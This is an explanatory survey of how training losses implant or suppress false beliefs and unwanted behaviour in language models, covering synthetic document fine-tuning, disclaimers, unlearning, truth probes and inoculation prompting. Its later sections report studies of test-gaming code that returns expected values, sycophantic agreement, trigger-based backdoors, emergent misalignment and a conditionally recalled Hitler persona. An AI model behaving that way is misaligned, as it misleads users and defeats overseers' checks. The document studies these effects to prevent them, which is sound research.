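# Training objectives for teaching a language model what is false or unwanted

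## How a training loss changes what a model says and believes

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions better fit a very large body of text. The loss is the formula that scores each prediction, and the training objective is the choice of which loss to apply to which text. The standard objective, next-token likelihood, raises the probability of whatever the text contains, including things the developers do not want the model to adopt. For example, when a writer quotes a falsehood in order to correct it, training on the correction can teach the model the falsehood.

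Researchers have tried many other objectives on this problem. Some lower the probability of chosen words, some skip parts of the text, some compare pairs of answers, and some try to remove knowledge the model already has. *Negated content* means the claim or behaviour that the training data marks as false or unwanted. The example used throughout is from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). *Believe It or Not* trained models to accept invented facts, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F (the true figure is 350 °F).

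### From a line of text to a change in the weights

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any context it computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a four-word illustration. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

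In training, the right answer at each position is the token y that comes next in the text. The loss at that position is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gave y and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero when p(y) is 1 and grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero.

The gradient tells how the loss responds to a small change in each logit. Since log p(y) equals z_y − log Σ_j e^(z_j), differentiating gives

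∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1[i = y]

where the last term is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) contains the short derivation in full. Gradient descent then moves each number a little way against its gradient, and the learning rate η sets how far.

Suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens, the context is "Cakes bake at", and the training document continues with "450". With η = 1, one step looks like this:

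| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Gradient | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 2.00 | 0.665 | +0.665 | 1.33 | 0.452 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.245 | +0.245 | 0.76 | 0.253 |
| 450 | 0.00 | 0.090 | −0.910 | 0.91 | 0.295 |

The step more than triples the probability of the false figure, and the loss falls from 2.41 to 1.22. Real training steps are far smaller, and there are many thousands of them. The probability of 400 also rose slightly, although the document never mentioned it. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that the next-token loss holds down competing tokens only implicitly, because probabilities must sum to 1. The competitors lose probability as a group, but a particular one may gain. The loss has no term that marks a token as one to avoid, and the unlikelihood loss later adds such a term.

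Training changes the weights, which changes the logits. In the last layer, the logit of a token is the dot product of that token's row of output weights and the hidden state h, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the context. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives the gradient for a token's row as (p_i − 1[i = y]) times h, summed over the training positions. A training step therefore moves the row for "450" towards h and the row for "350" away from it. The table above is exact if only these output weights change and h has length 1.

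If the document instead reads "It is false that cakes bake at 450 °F", the target token at the figure is still "450", and the training step still raises its probability. That is correct for this context, since "450" does follow "It is false that cakes bake at" in the document. The harm comes if the increase carries over to the plain context "Cakes bake at". When the step changes only the output weights, each logit in the plain context changes by the amount it changed in the denial context, multiplied by h·h′, the overlap between the two hidden states. With an overlap of one half and the same starting logits, the probability of "450" in the plain context rises from 0.090 to 0.170.

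*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the general version, which comes from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. For a small step on prompt x with target y, the log-probabilities at another prompt x′ change by approximately

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gradient from the table. K measures how far the weights that control the logits at x also control those at x′, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The result therefore depends heavily on K, and so on how differently the model processes the claim with and without its warning. Nothing in the next-token loss makes K small. Other training text can offset the damage, for instance by repeating the true figure in plain sentences, but the warning then contributes little to the correction.

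### Disbelief, avoidance and forgetting

Developers who put negated content into training data may want different results. *Disbelief* means the model denies the claim when asked and reasons as if it were false. *Avoidance* means the model does not produce the content, whether or not it has learned it. *Forgetting* means the model can no longer supply the content, even when a user presses for it or someone briefly retrains the model.

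A model that answers every question about cakes with "350 °F, and ignore anyone who tells you 450" disbelieves the claim that cakes should be baked at 450 °F, but it has not forgotten the claim and does not avoid mentioning it. This is harmless for a baking tip. If the content were instructions for making a poison, a disapproving note would not help, because the model would still reveal them.

A second model never prints "450 °F" but still acts on the claim. When asked to program an oven in Celsius, it sets the dial to 232 degrees, which is the same temperature.

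A third model has lost the 450 figure completely, so it cannot volunteer it either. But it can correct a user who insists on 450 only if it retains the right answer, 350, and an imprecise attempt at forgetting may have removed that as well. Forgetting a claim even conflicts with disbelieving it, because a model has to retain the claim in some form to recognise it and call it false.

These gaps also appear in experiments. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to speak as historical characters, using 300 question-and-answer examples per character. The models adopted their character's identity in 98.4% of test answers. The researchers then wrote a false belief from the period into a model's reply and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The models stood by the false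 belief 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for statements that were true both then and now.

A model can also learn to avoid saying something that it has not forgotten. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it stopped completing a memorised secret, then retrained it on the secret. One kind of edit failed after a single gradient step, while the unedited model took two steps to reach the same threshold. Further training on background text that left out the secret did not undo the suppression, so the edit had an effect, but it had not removed the secret. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes most gradient-based unlearning methods as behavioural suppression of this kind. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) suggests that this happens because training can make a model's output stage insensitive to a fact while the layers beneath still encode it. Some developers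 openly accept suppression, and *SoK* (2025), another survey, treats it as a pragmatic goal in its own right because true removal is hard to carry out and harder to guarantee.

### What researchers measure

The most direct measurement is the log-probability of the claim as a string. The researcher takes a sentence such as "Cakes bake at 450 °F", adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and compares the total with that of a reference model, a frozen copy from before training. In the worked example, the log-probability of the figure alone rises from −2.41 to −1.22. This measurement takes little compute and detects changes too small to show in a handful of sampled answers. But it covers only one wording in one context, and training may have moved the probability to a paraphrase. Denials of the claim also contain the string, so training on many corrections may make it more probable. A low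 probability also doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model never generated the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although its internal states ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

Questions come closer to what a user would see. A direct question asks for the baking temperature. An indirect one never mentions the claim but has an answer that depends on it. Slocum and colleagues used three sorts of indirect question:

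- practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven;
- questions about consequences, such as heat-safety rules in commercial bakeries;
- rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false figure or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

It is easier to train a model to state a false fact when asked directly than to use it in indirect tasks. When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of training documents (40,000) from a wider range of prompts, direct answers hardly changed, but the models used the false fact much more in indirect tasks. A model can also be pretending when it answers directly. Models prompted to pretend a false fact was true did well on open-ended questions about it, but did badly once the researchers also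 told them to scrutinise their reasoning. On indirect questions, a model may accept the claim but fail to connect it with the topic, such as a maintenance budget.

Another risk with yes-or-no answers is that a model may lean towards one answer in general. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models judged whether conclusions followed logically, adding four worked examples to the prompt moved their threshold for answering from 4.64 standard deviations off centre to almost zero. The models' ranking of the cases largely stayed the same, so much of what looked like missing knowledge was a badly placed threshold.

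The third measurement is the rate of unprompted mentions. The researcher asks about something else, such as how to open a café, and counts how often the model brings up oven temperatures. Slocum and colleagues used questions that ranged from closely related to unrelated, and added some with trigger words chosen to provoke a mention. Of the four measurements, this one bears most directly on avoidance. It provides little evidence about belief, because the count includes any mention of the subject, true or false, so a model that warns against 450 °F scores the same as one that recommends it. A low count doesn't show that the belief is gone either, since the same researchers found ways of training that cut the mentions sharply but left most of the implanted belief in place.

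The last method uses probes, which don't rely on the model's answers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes that text. The common linear form computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold. Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on true and false general-knowledge statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. If the model's training had fully worked, the probe would classify the 450 statement as true and the 350 statement as false.

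Probes have several known faults, including one that complicates the study of negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes gave inverted results on negated statements, classifying true ones as false. Such a probe would mark "Cakes do not bake at 450 °F" as false. The problem disappears in the middle layers, so a study's findings can depend on which layer it probes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes trained on one task often failed on another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both stress that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations but does not show whether the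 model uses it.

Sturgeon and colleagues add that their truth probes may partly track how likely a statement sounds. They compared the models' behaviour with probe scores, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. An intensive form of character training raised the scores of period falsehoods by only 0.124, yet the models defended them 62% of the time. Training on harmful advice raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and those models defended false claims 56% of the time. Within the role-play models, a statement's probe score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it, with an average correlation of 0.21. Agreement between probes and answers is therefore stronger evidence than either alone.

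### Reading a warning and training on one

A warning in a prompt works differently from a warning in the training data because prompting does not change the weights. It changes "just the context and the activations in the network", as Jurafsky and Martin put it. If a user pastes in a document about cakes headed "The following is false" and then asks about cakes, the model has both the heading and the claim in its context as it computes the answer, and it can use the heading to interpret the claim. The effect disappears when the document is removed.

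After training, the document is gone and only the changes to the weights remain, to which every token contributed. The tokens of the heading made the model more likely to write such headings, and the tokens of the claim made the claim more likely in that context and, to the extent that K allows, in others. A user who later asks how hot the oven should be won't include the heading, so the warning will help only if training stored its connection to the claim in a form that works without the heading.

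There is good evidence that training often fails to store connections of this sort. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared giving a model the same facts in the prompt and through fine-tuning. In one test, the model had to name fictional celebrities from their descriptions. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it scored close to the maximum. After fine-tuning on names followed by descriptions, it scored close to zero, because it always chose names that had appeared as targets in training. The gap was smaller in other tests, and the fine-tuned model could reverse some facts when they belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge.

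None of those facts came with a warning, so the comparison bears on negation only by analogy. Slocum and colleagues tested documents that did carry a disclaimer. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily recognised that they were false, but training on them (a method called synthetic document fine-tuning) still implanted all but the most implausible claims. Lampinen and colleagues partly solved the problem they had found. They had a model draw inferences from the facts while the facts were in its prompt, then added those inferences to the training data. The fine-tuned model then scored almost as well on the celebrity test as the prompted one. The equivalent for cakes would be a document that gives the warning and then spells out what follows from it, including the recipe that calls for 350 °F.

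## Next-token training on documents labelled as false

False text often carries only a short label, and everything below the label reads as if it were true. Slocum and colleagues trained models on such documents as part of a larger study of how deeply fine-tuning can implant a false belief. Most of the documents in the study had no label, and the runs on those documents provide a baseline for measuring whether a label reduces belief.

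### How synthetic documents implant a fact

The study used 24 claims in four classes, ranked by how plausible each would seem to a model beforehand. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its original training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
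| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned the tariffs of April 2025 before they took effect |

The cake claim is therefore one of the least plausible, and this affects how far the results below apply to it.

For each claim, the researchers prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. In the world of the cake claim, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. A language model then listed kinds of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and revised each one once. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture with next-token likelihood,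 using a separate model for each claim.

Belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious claims needed more. The probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

The implanted beliefs persisted when challenged. Belief fell only slightly when the researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. When a second language model argued against the claim for four turns, the fine-tuned models often argued back, citing details from the invented world. Longer reasoning also made almost no difference. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, wrote that 350 °F is common advice for cakes but still answered 450 °F.

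Egregious claims were the exception. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true. But stricter probes, trained on a model with 20 implanted falsehoods and 20 implanted truths, caught most of the falsehoods, missing all five dated after the cutoff and some dated shortly before it. The probes' success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because they seem to have relied partly on how surprising a statement sounded, and the synthetic documents were full of words like "unexpected".

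Other experiments found shallower effects. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false content, then had them play a card game in which the right choice depended on the same facts. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time. In the game, false choices were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than in models given matched truthful training. Later training on the truth corrected the direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them. A disclaimer that changed only a model's direct answers would therefore be a weak safeguard, as would a later correction.

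### Disclaimers and the instruction to pretend

In the labelled runs, every document opened with a disclaimer. The generic version described the text as synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version added a summary of the invented world and identified the false parts. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims and had little or no effect on the other three classes. A more conspicuous label, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", had the same effects.

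When asked, the original Llama model recognised the labelled documents as false. It also rated the unlabelled documents for most claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as the labelled ones, but training on them still changed its beliefs. So the label may have added little information that the model could not already infer. After fine-tuning, models rated documents on the topic they were trained on as more realistic than the original model had, and for some plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

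Putting disclaimers in conversations reduced belief in egregious claims but not in more plausible ones. The researchers generated chats in which the assistant states the false claim, added a disclaimer at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's answer, and trained the model on both the question and the answer. Belief in egregious claims fell slightly more when the disclaimer was in the question.

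One system prompt, a block of instructions placed at the start of the training chats, did prevent belief. It described the invented world, called it false, and told the model to pretend to the user that it was true. When the researchers tested the models without this prompt, the models showed no implanted belief in any of the classes.

The same kind of instruction worked less well at the top of a document. It prevented belief in the egregious claims but not in the more plausible ones, and it substantially lowered scores on a test that presents the true and false accounts side by side. Neither the chat format nor the instruction can explain the success by itself, because disclaimers in chats had failed and the instruction only partly worked in documents. The combination worked, but these comparisons do not show how much depended on placing the instruction in a system prompt.

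### What the loss leaves open

Write d for the disclaimer and c for the text of the claim that follows it. If training covers both, the loss on the document is

L = −log p(d) − Σ_t log p(c_t | d, c_<t)

where c_t is the claim's token at position t and c_<t stands for the tokens before it. Every token of the claim earns a lower loss by becoming more probable after the disclaimer. The probability of the claim without the disclaimer appears nowhere in the formula. A model can therefore reduce this loss by learning to write the claim only after a disclaimer, or by learning to write it everywhere. The two rules fit the data equally well, and training will tend towards whichever is easier to reach from the existing weights.

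The 40,000 web pages had no disclaimers, so they could in principle have favoured the narrower rule. But few of them would have given an oven temperature for cakes. They raise the loss of a model that brings up cakes in an article about football, but have almost no effect on the loss of a model that answers "450" when someone asks about cakes.

Training on an unlabelled sentence with the true figure does separate the two rules. In the worked example from the previous section, one training step on the denial raised the probability of "450" in the plain context from 0.090 to 0.170. Suppose the next step trains on "Cakes bake at 350 °F", with the same learning rate and the same overlap of one half between contexts. The probability of "450" falls to 0.117 in the plain context and is 0.258 in the denial context. More steps of both kinds would widen the gap.

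Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, taught a model a rule that depends on a label. They wanted a single model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact, and excluded the tag from the loss. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the share of answers that followed the tagged fact without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

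At the lowest of three learning rates, belief in the false facts stayed at the untrained level when the tag was absent. At twice and four times that rate, belief rose even without the tag. With the tag, all three rates gave the same belief within 64 steps. A developer who checked only the labelled context would therefore have seen no difference between a model that had learned to make the claims only after the label and one that had learned to make them everywhere.

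Sutradhar and Roger's label differed from a disclaimer in two ways that probably helped. It presented the fact as true, and its content varied between documents, so the model could use it to improve its predictions. Their full training mixture also included ordinary questions with no tag, answered by the original model. Training on these directly penalised changes to the model's untagged behaviour, whereas the loss on disclaimed documents does not.

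The two rules may also explain why disclaimers helped with egregious claims. A model that adopts an inverse cube law everywhere gets worse at predicting much of the text about planets and falling objects that it already predicts well. Confining the law to labelled documents may be a smaller change. A false result from a Kansas referendum conflicts with much less, so the model can adopt it everywhere with little increase in loss. This is an inference from the loss, and Slocum and colleagues did not test it.

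They did explain the pretend instruction's effect by suggesting that it directs the weight changes into a part of the model that handles role-play and leaves its ordinary answers alone. A related possibility is that the instruction shrinks the gradient. If it raised the probability of "450" from 0.09 to 0.95, the gradient at that token would shrink from −0.91 to −0.05, leaving little to learn. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the invented world and so should have made its figures easier to predict. The instruction also gives the assistant a reason to assert the claim, and that reason no longer applies when the instruction is removed. A method called inoculation prompting uses a similar idea.

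The strength of the implanted belief also depends on which parts of the text the loss covers. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on chats without disclaimers, computing the loss either on the assistant's turns alone, as is usual, or on both sides. Leaving out the user's turns weakened the implanted belief, while training on both sides worked as well as training on documents. The users in these chats ask leading questions, for instance about "critical temperature standards", so their turns may carry part of the claim. But leaving them out also reduces the amount of text the model trains on, and the comparison does not separate this effect from the loss of the users' content.

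### Putting the negation inside the sentence

A writer can also deny the claim directly, as in "Cakes are not baked at 450 °F". After "Cakes are", the target token is "not", so the training step lowers the combined probability of all other continuations, including "baked". The model is still trained to predict "450", but only when "not" appears a few words earlier. In a labelled document, the sentence containing the figure is a plain assertion, and the warning may be hundreds of tokens earlier.

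The hidden state at the figure should then differ more from that of the plain claim, and less of the increase in probability should carry over. This is also an inference, and it holds only if processing "not" changes the model's hidden state at the figure. Models vary in how well they handle negation.

*Represented but misread* (2026) examined statements about which country a city is in. The researchers trained a probe on plain statements and tested it on negated ones. They measured its performance as d′, the number of standard deviations by which the average score of true statements exceeds that of false ones. A negative d′ means the probe tends to score false statements higher. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, d′ was −1.28 and −1.43. The probe's direction tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, which trains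 a base model on example answers, d′ was +0.69 and +3.05. But the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged negated statements perfectly.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that even recent models repeated the original answer for 37–71% of negated questions, for instance answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" The researchers traced correct handling of negation to components that suppress the original answer and promote another from the same category.

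Those two studies tested how models read negation. A small experiment in Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, comes closer to testing what models learn by training on it. The researchers trained a model on statements that an invented name "is" or "is not" a particular famous person. When they asked who the name referred to, the model was more likely to name the person in the statement after training on "is" than after training on "is not". When they asked about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, "is" had no such advantage. These indirect questions are the better test of disbelief, and there is no sign that "not" affected the answers to them.

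### Learning which sources to trust

If a model had learned during its original training that some sources are unreliable, it might discount their claims in later training without any explicit penalty. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in their main experiment that this can happen. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with invented aliases. Some training texts defined an alias with a tag, the alias and a name, in that order, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate texts contained questions about the alias, such as what xyz did, along with the answer ("Queen").

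The two tags were random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, while those with the unreliable tag never did. A model that relied on the unreliable definitions would therefore predict those answers badly.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. The model then answered questions about an alias better if its definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, even though the training losses on the two kinds of definition were practically the same. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

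The model only partly distrusted the unreliable definitions. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with unreliable definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it had absorbed some of the false information even though this made the questions harder to answer. When asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one, which is difficult to reconcile with learned trust. The researchers could not explain this, although the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages.

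They propose that training aligns the gradients of reliable definitions with those of the related questions, so that a step on a definition also improves the answers. In support of this, they found that before the model had seen any second-stage definitions, the gradients for definition and question already pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag. The factor K in the previous section's formula describes this kind of carry-over, which the first stage of training had altered here. Linear probes could not recover the tag from the model's activations when it answered, which makes it unlikely that the model simply recalls the tag at that point and ignores the definition if the tag is bad.

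Slocum and colleagues looked for similar effects in realistic documents and found little. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none, and belief stayed the same. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but this change also made the documents more generic. It mattered far more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim clearly and directly. The researchers also tried first training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining how synthetic document fine-tuning works, which made no difference.

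The two studies are compatible. In the experiment with aliases, the tags predicted reliability perfectly, and trusting the wrong one raised the training loss on thousands of questions. When the researchers made the tags uninformative, the model stopped distinguishing between them. In ordinary web text, a famous name or a disclaimer is probably a much weaker guide to reliability. Slocum and colleagues also repeated each claim across 40,000 documents, which could overwhelm a small difference in trust.

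Increasing model size may not solve the problem by itself. Implicit meta-learning first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with size, so larger models might make better use of labels. But when Slocum and colleagues implanted unlabelled claims in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

### Salience and other side effects

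Training on documents about one topic also makes a model bring it up more often, an effect that Slocum and colleagues call salience. For example, one model had learned a false account of how the drug Relyvrio was approved to treat the nerve disease ALS. It mentioned treatments like Relyvrio when asked for advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy.

The researchers then told fine-tuned models that they had recently been trained on some false information, and asked what it might be. Some models named the implanted topic. When the researchers said the information was true, the models named the topic about as often. Evidently, the models named what was prominent to them, whether or not it was true. One should therefore not expect a "false" label to make a model avoid a topic, since the labelled document still trains the model on it.

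The researchers reduced salience by mixing in an equal share of web pages and by starting every synthetic document with a short tag, which they left out of the loss. The models learned to bring up the topic when they saw the tag, which never appeared in ordinary use. Together, these changes left the models almost unable to name what they had been trained on, but most of the implanted belief survived. This is probably because the web pages gave the models many examples of untagged text that did not mention the topic and almost none that contradicted the claim. Using 8,000 synthetic documents instead of 40,000 also reduced salience, but it weakened the belief too.

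*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The models often recalled an implanted fact when asked but failed to use it in a task where it mattered. The researchers removed the tag, and in some experiments the web pages, to make the facts more salient so that the models would use them more readily.

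The method has other drawbacks. Højmark and Scheurer found that some models no longer ended responses reliably and trailed off into random text, which affected 2–10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Scores on general tests of instruction-following and knowledge also fell. Sutradhar and Roger saw no loss on their own general tests, but models trained on a single false fact in the usual way became worse at judging whether people, places and things were real or fictional. The model trained with tagged facts kept most of that ability.

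## Training on unwanted content under an instruction that explains it

Slocum and colleagues found one way to train a model on a false claim without implanting it. They had the model assert the claim under an instruction to pretend, then removed the instruction. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to unwanted behaviour in general. Developers put an instruction that requests or permits the behaviour before training examples that show it. They train the model on these examples, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

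For an instruction s, a question x and an answer y, the loss is

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | s, x, y_<t)

This loss has the same form as the loss on a document with a disclaimer, but an inoculation prompt gives the model a reason to write the text rather than only marking it as wrong.

### Separating two habits in the same examples

Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried a harmless case, rewriting the answers to school maths problems in capitalised Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 to use both Spanish and capitals. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model answered unrelated questions in English, still often in capitals, although the fine-tuning answers were all in Spanish.

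A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave similar results. When the test prompt asked for concise answers, the model inoculated against Spanish wrote in English capitals 75% of the time, and the one inoculated against capitals wrote in ordinary lower-case Spanish 96% of the time. Without the request to be concise, the model inoculated against Spanish used English capitals 35% of the time, so the separation depends partly on the test prompt.

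The researchers also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may also give malicious advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour, but the models still wrote insecure code when tested without the instruction. The researchers suggest that this is because the instruction described the malice and not the coding habit.

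Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, targeted the narrow behaviour directly. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that cheat by returning the exact value a test expects. The inoculation prompts asked for this cheating, for instance by telling the model that its code should pass the given test and nothing else. With two of the four prompts, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than the original model, even though every training example cheated. It presumably learned the format and syntax from those examples.

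The method also worked in three other settings:

- Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which any mention of ambiance went with a high score.
- Gemma 2B learned to solve maths problems from conversations in which the user was always right, which also taught it to agree with users who were wrong.
- Qwen2-7B learned to write persuasive forum replies from examples that were also abusive.

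Suitable prompts reduced the unwanted habit in each case and mostly preserved the skill. Their effect depended heavily on wording. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced Gemma's false agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Developers also have to know what they want to prevent, but not always in detail. Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a secret trigger appeared. A prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" without naming it was enough to stop the trigger from causing wider misbehaviour.

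### Does the instruction work by removing surprise?

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. The cake example shows how this could work. One training step on "450" after a denial raised the probability of that answer in the plain context from 0.090 to 0.170. Suppose the training prompt had instead told the model to answer 450, so that the answer already had a probability of 0.95 under that prompt. With the same overlap of one half between contexts, the step would raise the probability in the plain context only to 0.093.

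Wichers and colleagues give a more general formula. Let T(M, C) be how strongly a model M shows a trait in context C. M₀ is the original model and M_s the model trained under instruction s, while C₀ is the plain context and C_s the context with the instruction. If training brings the trait to the level found in the data, T*, whenever the instruction is present, and a fraction k of that change carries over to the plain context, then

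T(M_s, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k · [T* − T(M₀, C_s)]

Suppose 90% of the training answers show the trait and k is one half. If the instruction already makes the original model show the trait 80% of the time, training raises the trait's rate in the plain context by only 5 percentage points. If the original model never shows the trait, with or without the instruction, the rate rises by 45 points.

The formula predicts that the prompts that most strongly elicit the behaviour before training will work best as inoculation prompts. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it worked as inoculation, in four settings. Irrelevant instructions, such as an instruction not to write code in C#, worked much worse.

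Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by first training an association into a model. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it speaks German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same German training made it speak German as Bob too. The Alice prompt therefore kept the training from changing Bob's language only when the model had already been taught that Alice speaks German.

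Other results fit less well. None of the prompts made the original Qwen2-7B cheat on programming problems, yet several still inoculated it. The model may have learned to follow the instruction early in training, after which cheating was no longer surprising, but the researchers did not test this.

Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love owls. This raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Instructions to love owls and instructions to hate them each prevented the increase, but an instruction to love birds did not. This pattern is hard to explain if the instructions work by making a love of owls less surprising. The researchers suspect that the training mainly makes the word "owl" more prominent.

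The instruction can also suppress a trait the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness during training kept the model from becoming playful, but also from becoming empathetic, probably because playful answers tend to be warm too. A prompt that elicits a false claim might similarly interfere with learning true statements that usually accompany it.

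### What remains behind the prompt

Training on bad answers under such an instruction may make the model better at misbehaving on request, because the loss raises the probability of every token in those answers when the instruction is present. Wichers and colleagues found this effect in two of the six models they tested. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to the training data. However, the model trained on abusive forum replies was less abusive when asked to be mean than a model trained without inoculation.

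In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined what brings the behaviour back. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 used a distinctive answer format, which the tests also used. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

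The researchers trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one of them, which they left out of the later analysis. In most of the others, the persona almost disappeared when there was no system prompt. When they restored the instruction, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Some also did so when given "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

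Less surprise can't fully explain this result. An untrained model told to adopt an unexpected character would presumably seldom choose Hitler, so the training must have taught it to do so. The change stayed largely within contexts that resembled the instruction. In the formula, k was close to zero, whereas Wichers and colleagues had found values near 1 when they tested it with GPT-4.1 mini. Inoculation can therefore work either by leaving the model little to learn or by confining what it learns to a particular context.

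Whether the unwanted behavior stays confined to the training context is less predictable, because nobody specifies where that context ends. When the instruction was instead about answering as a well-known person of the 20th century might, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only under very similar prompts. Models trained on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" misbehaved when given the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not affect the original model.

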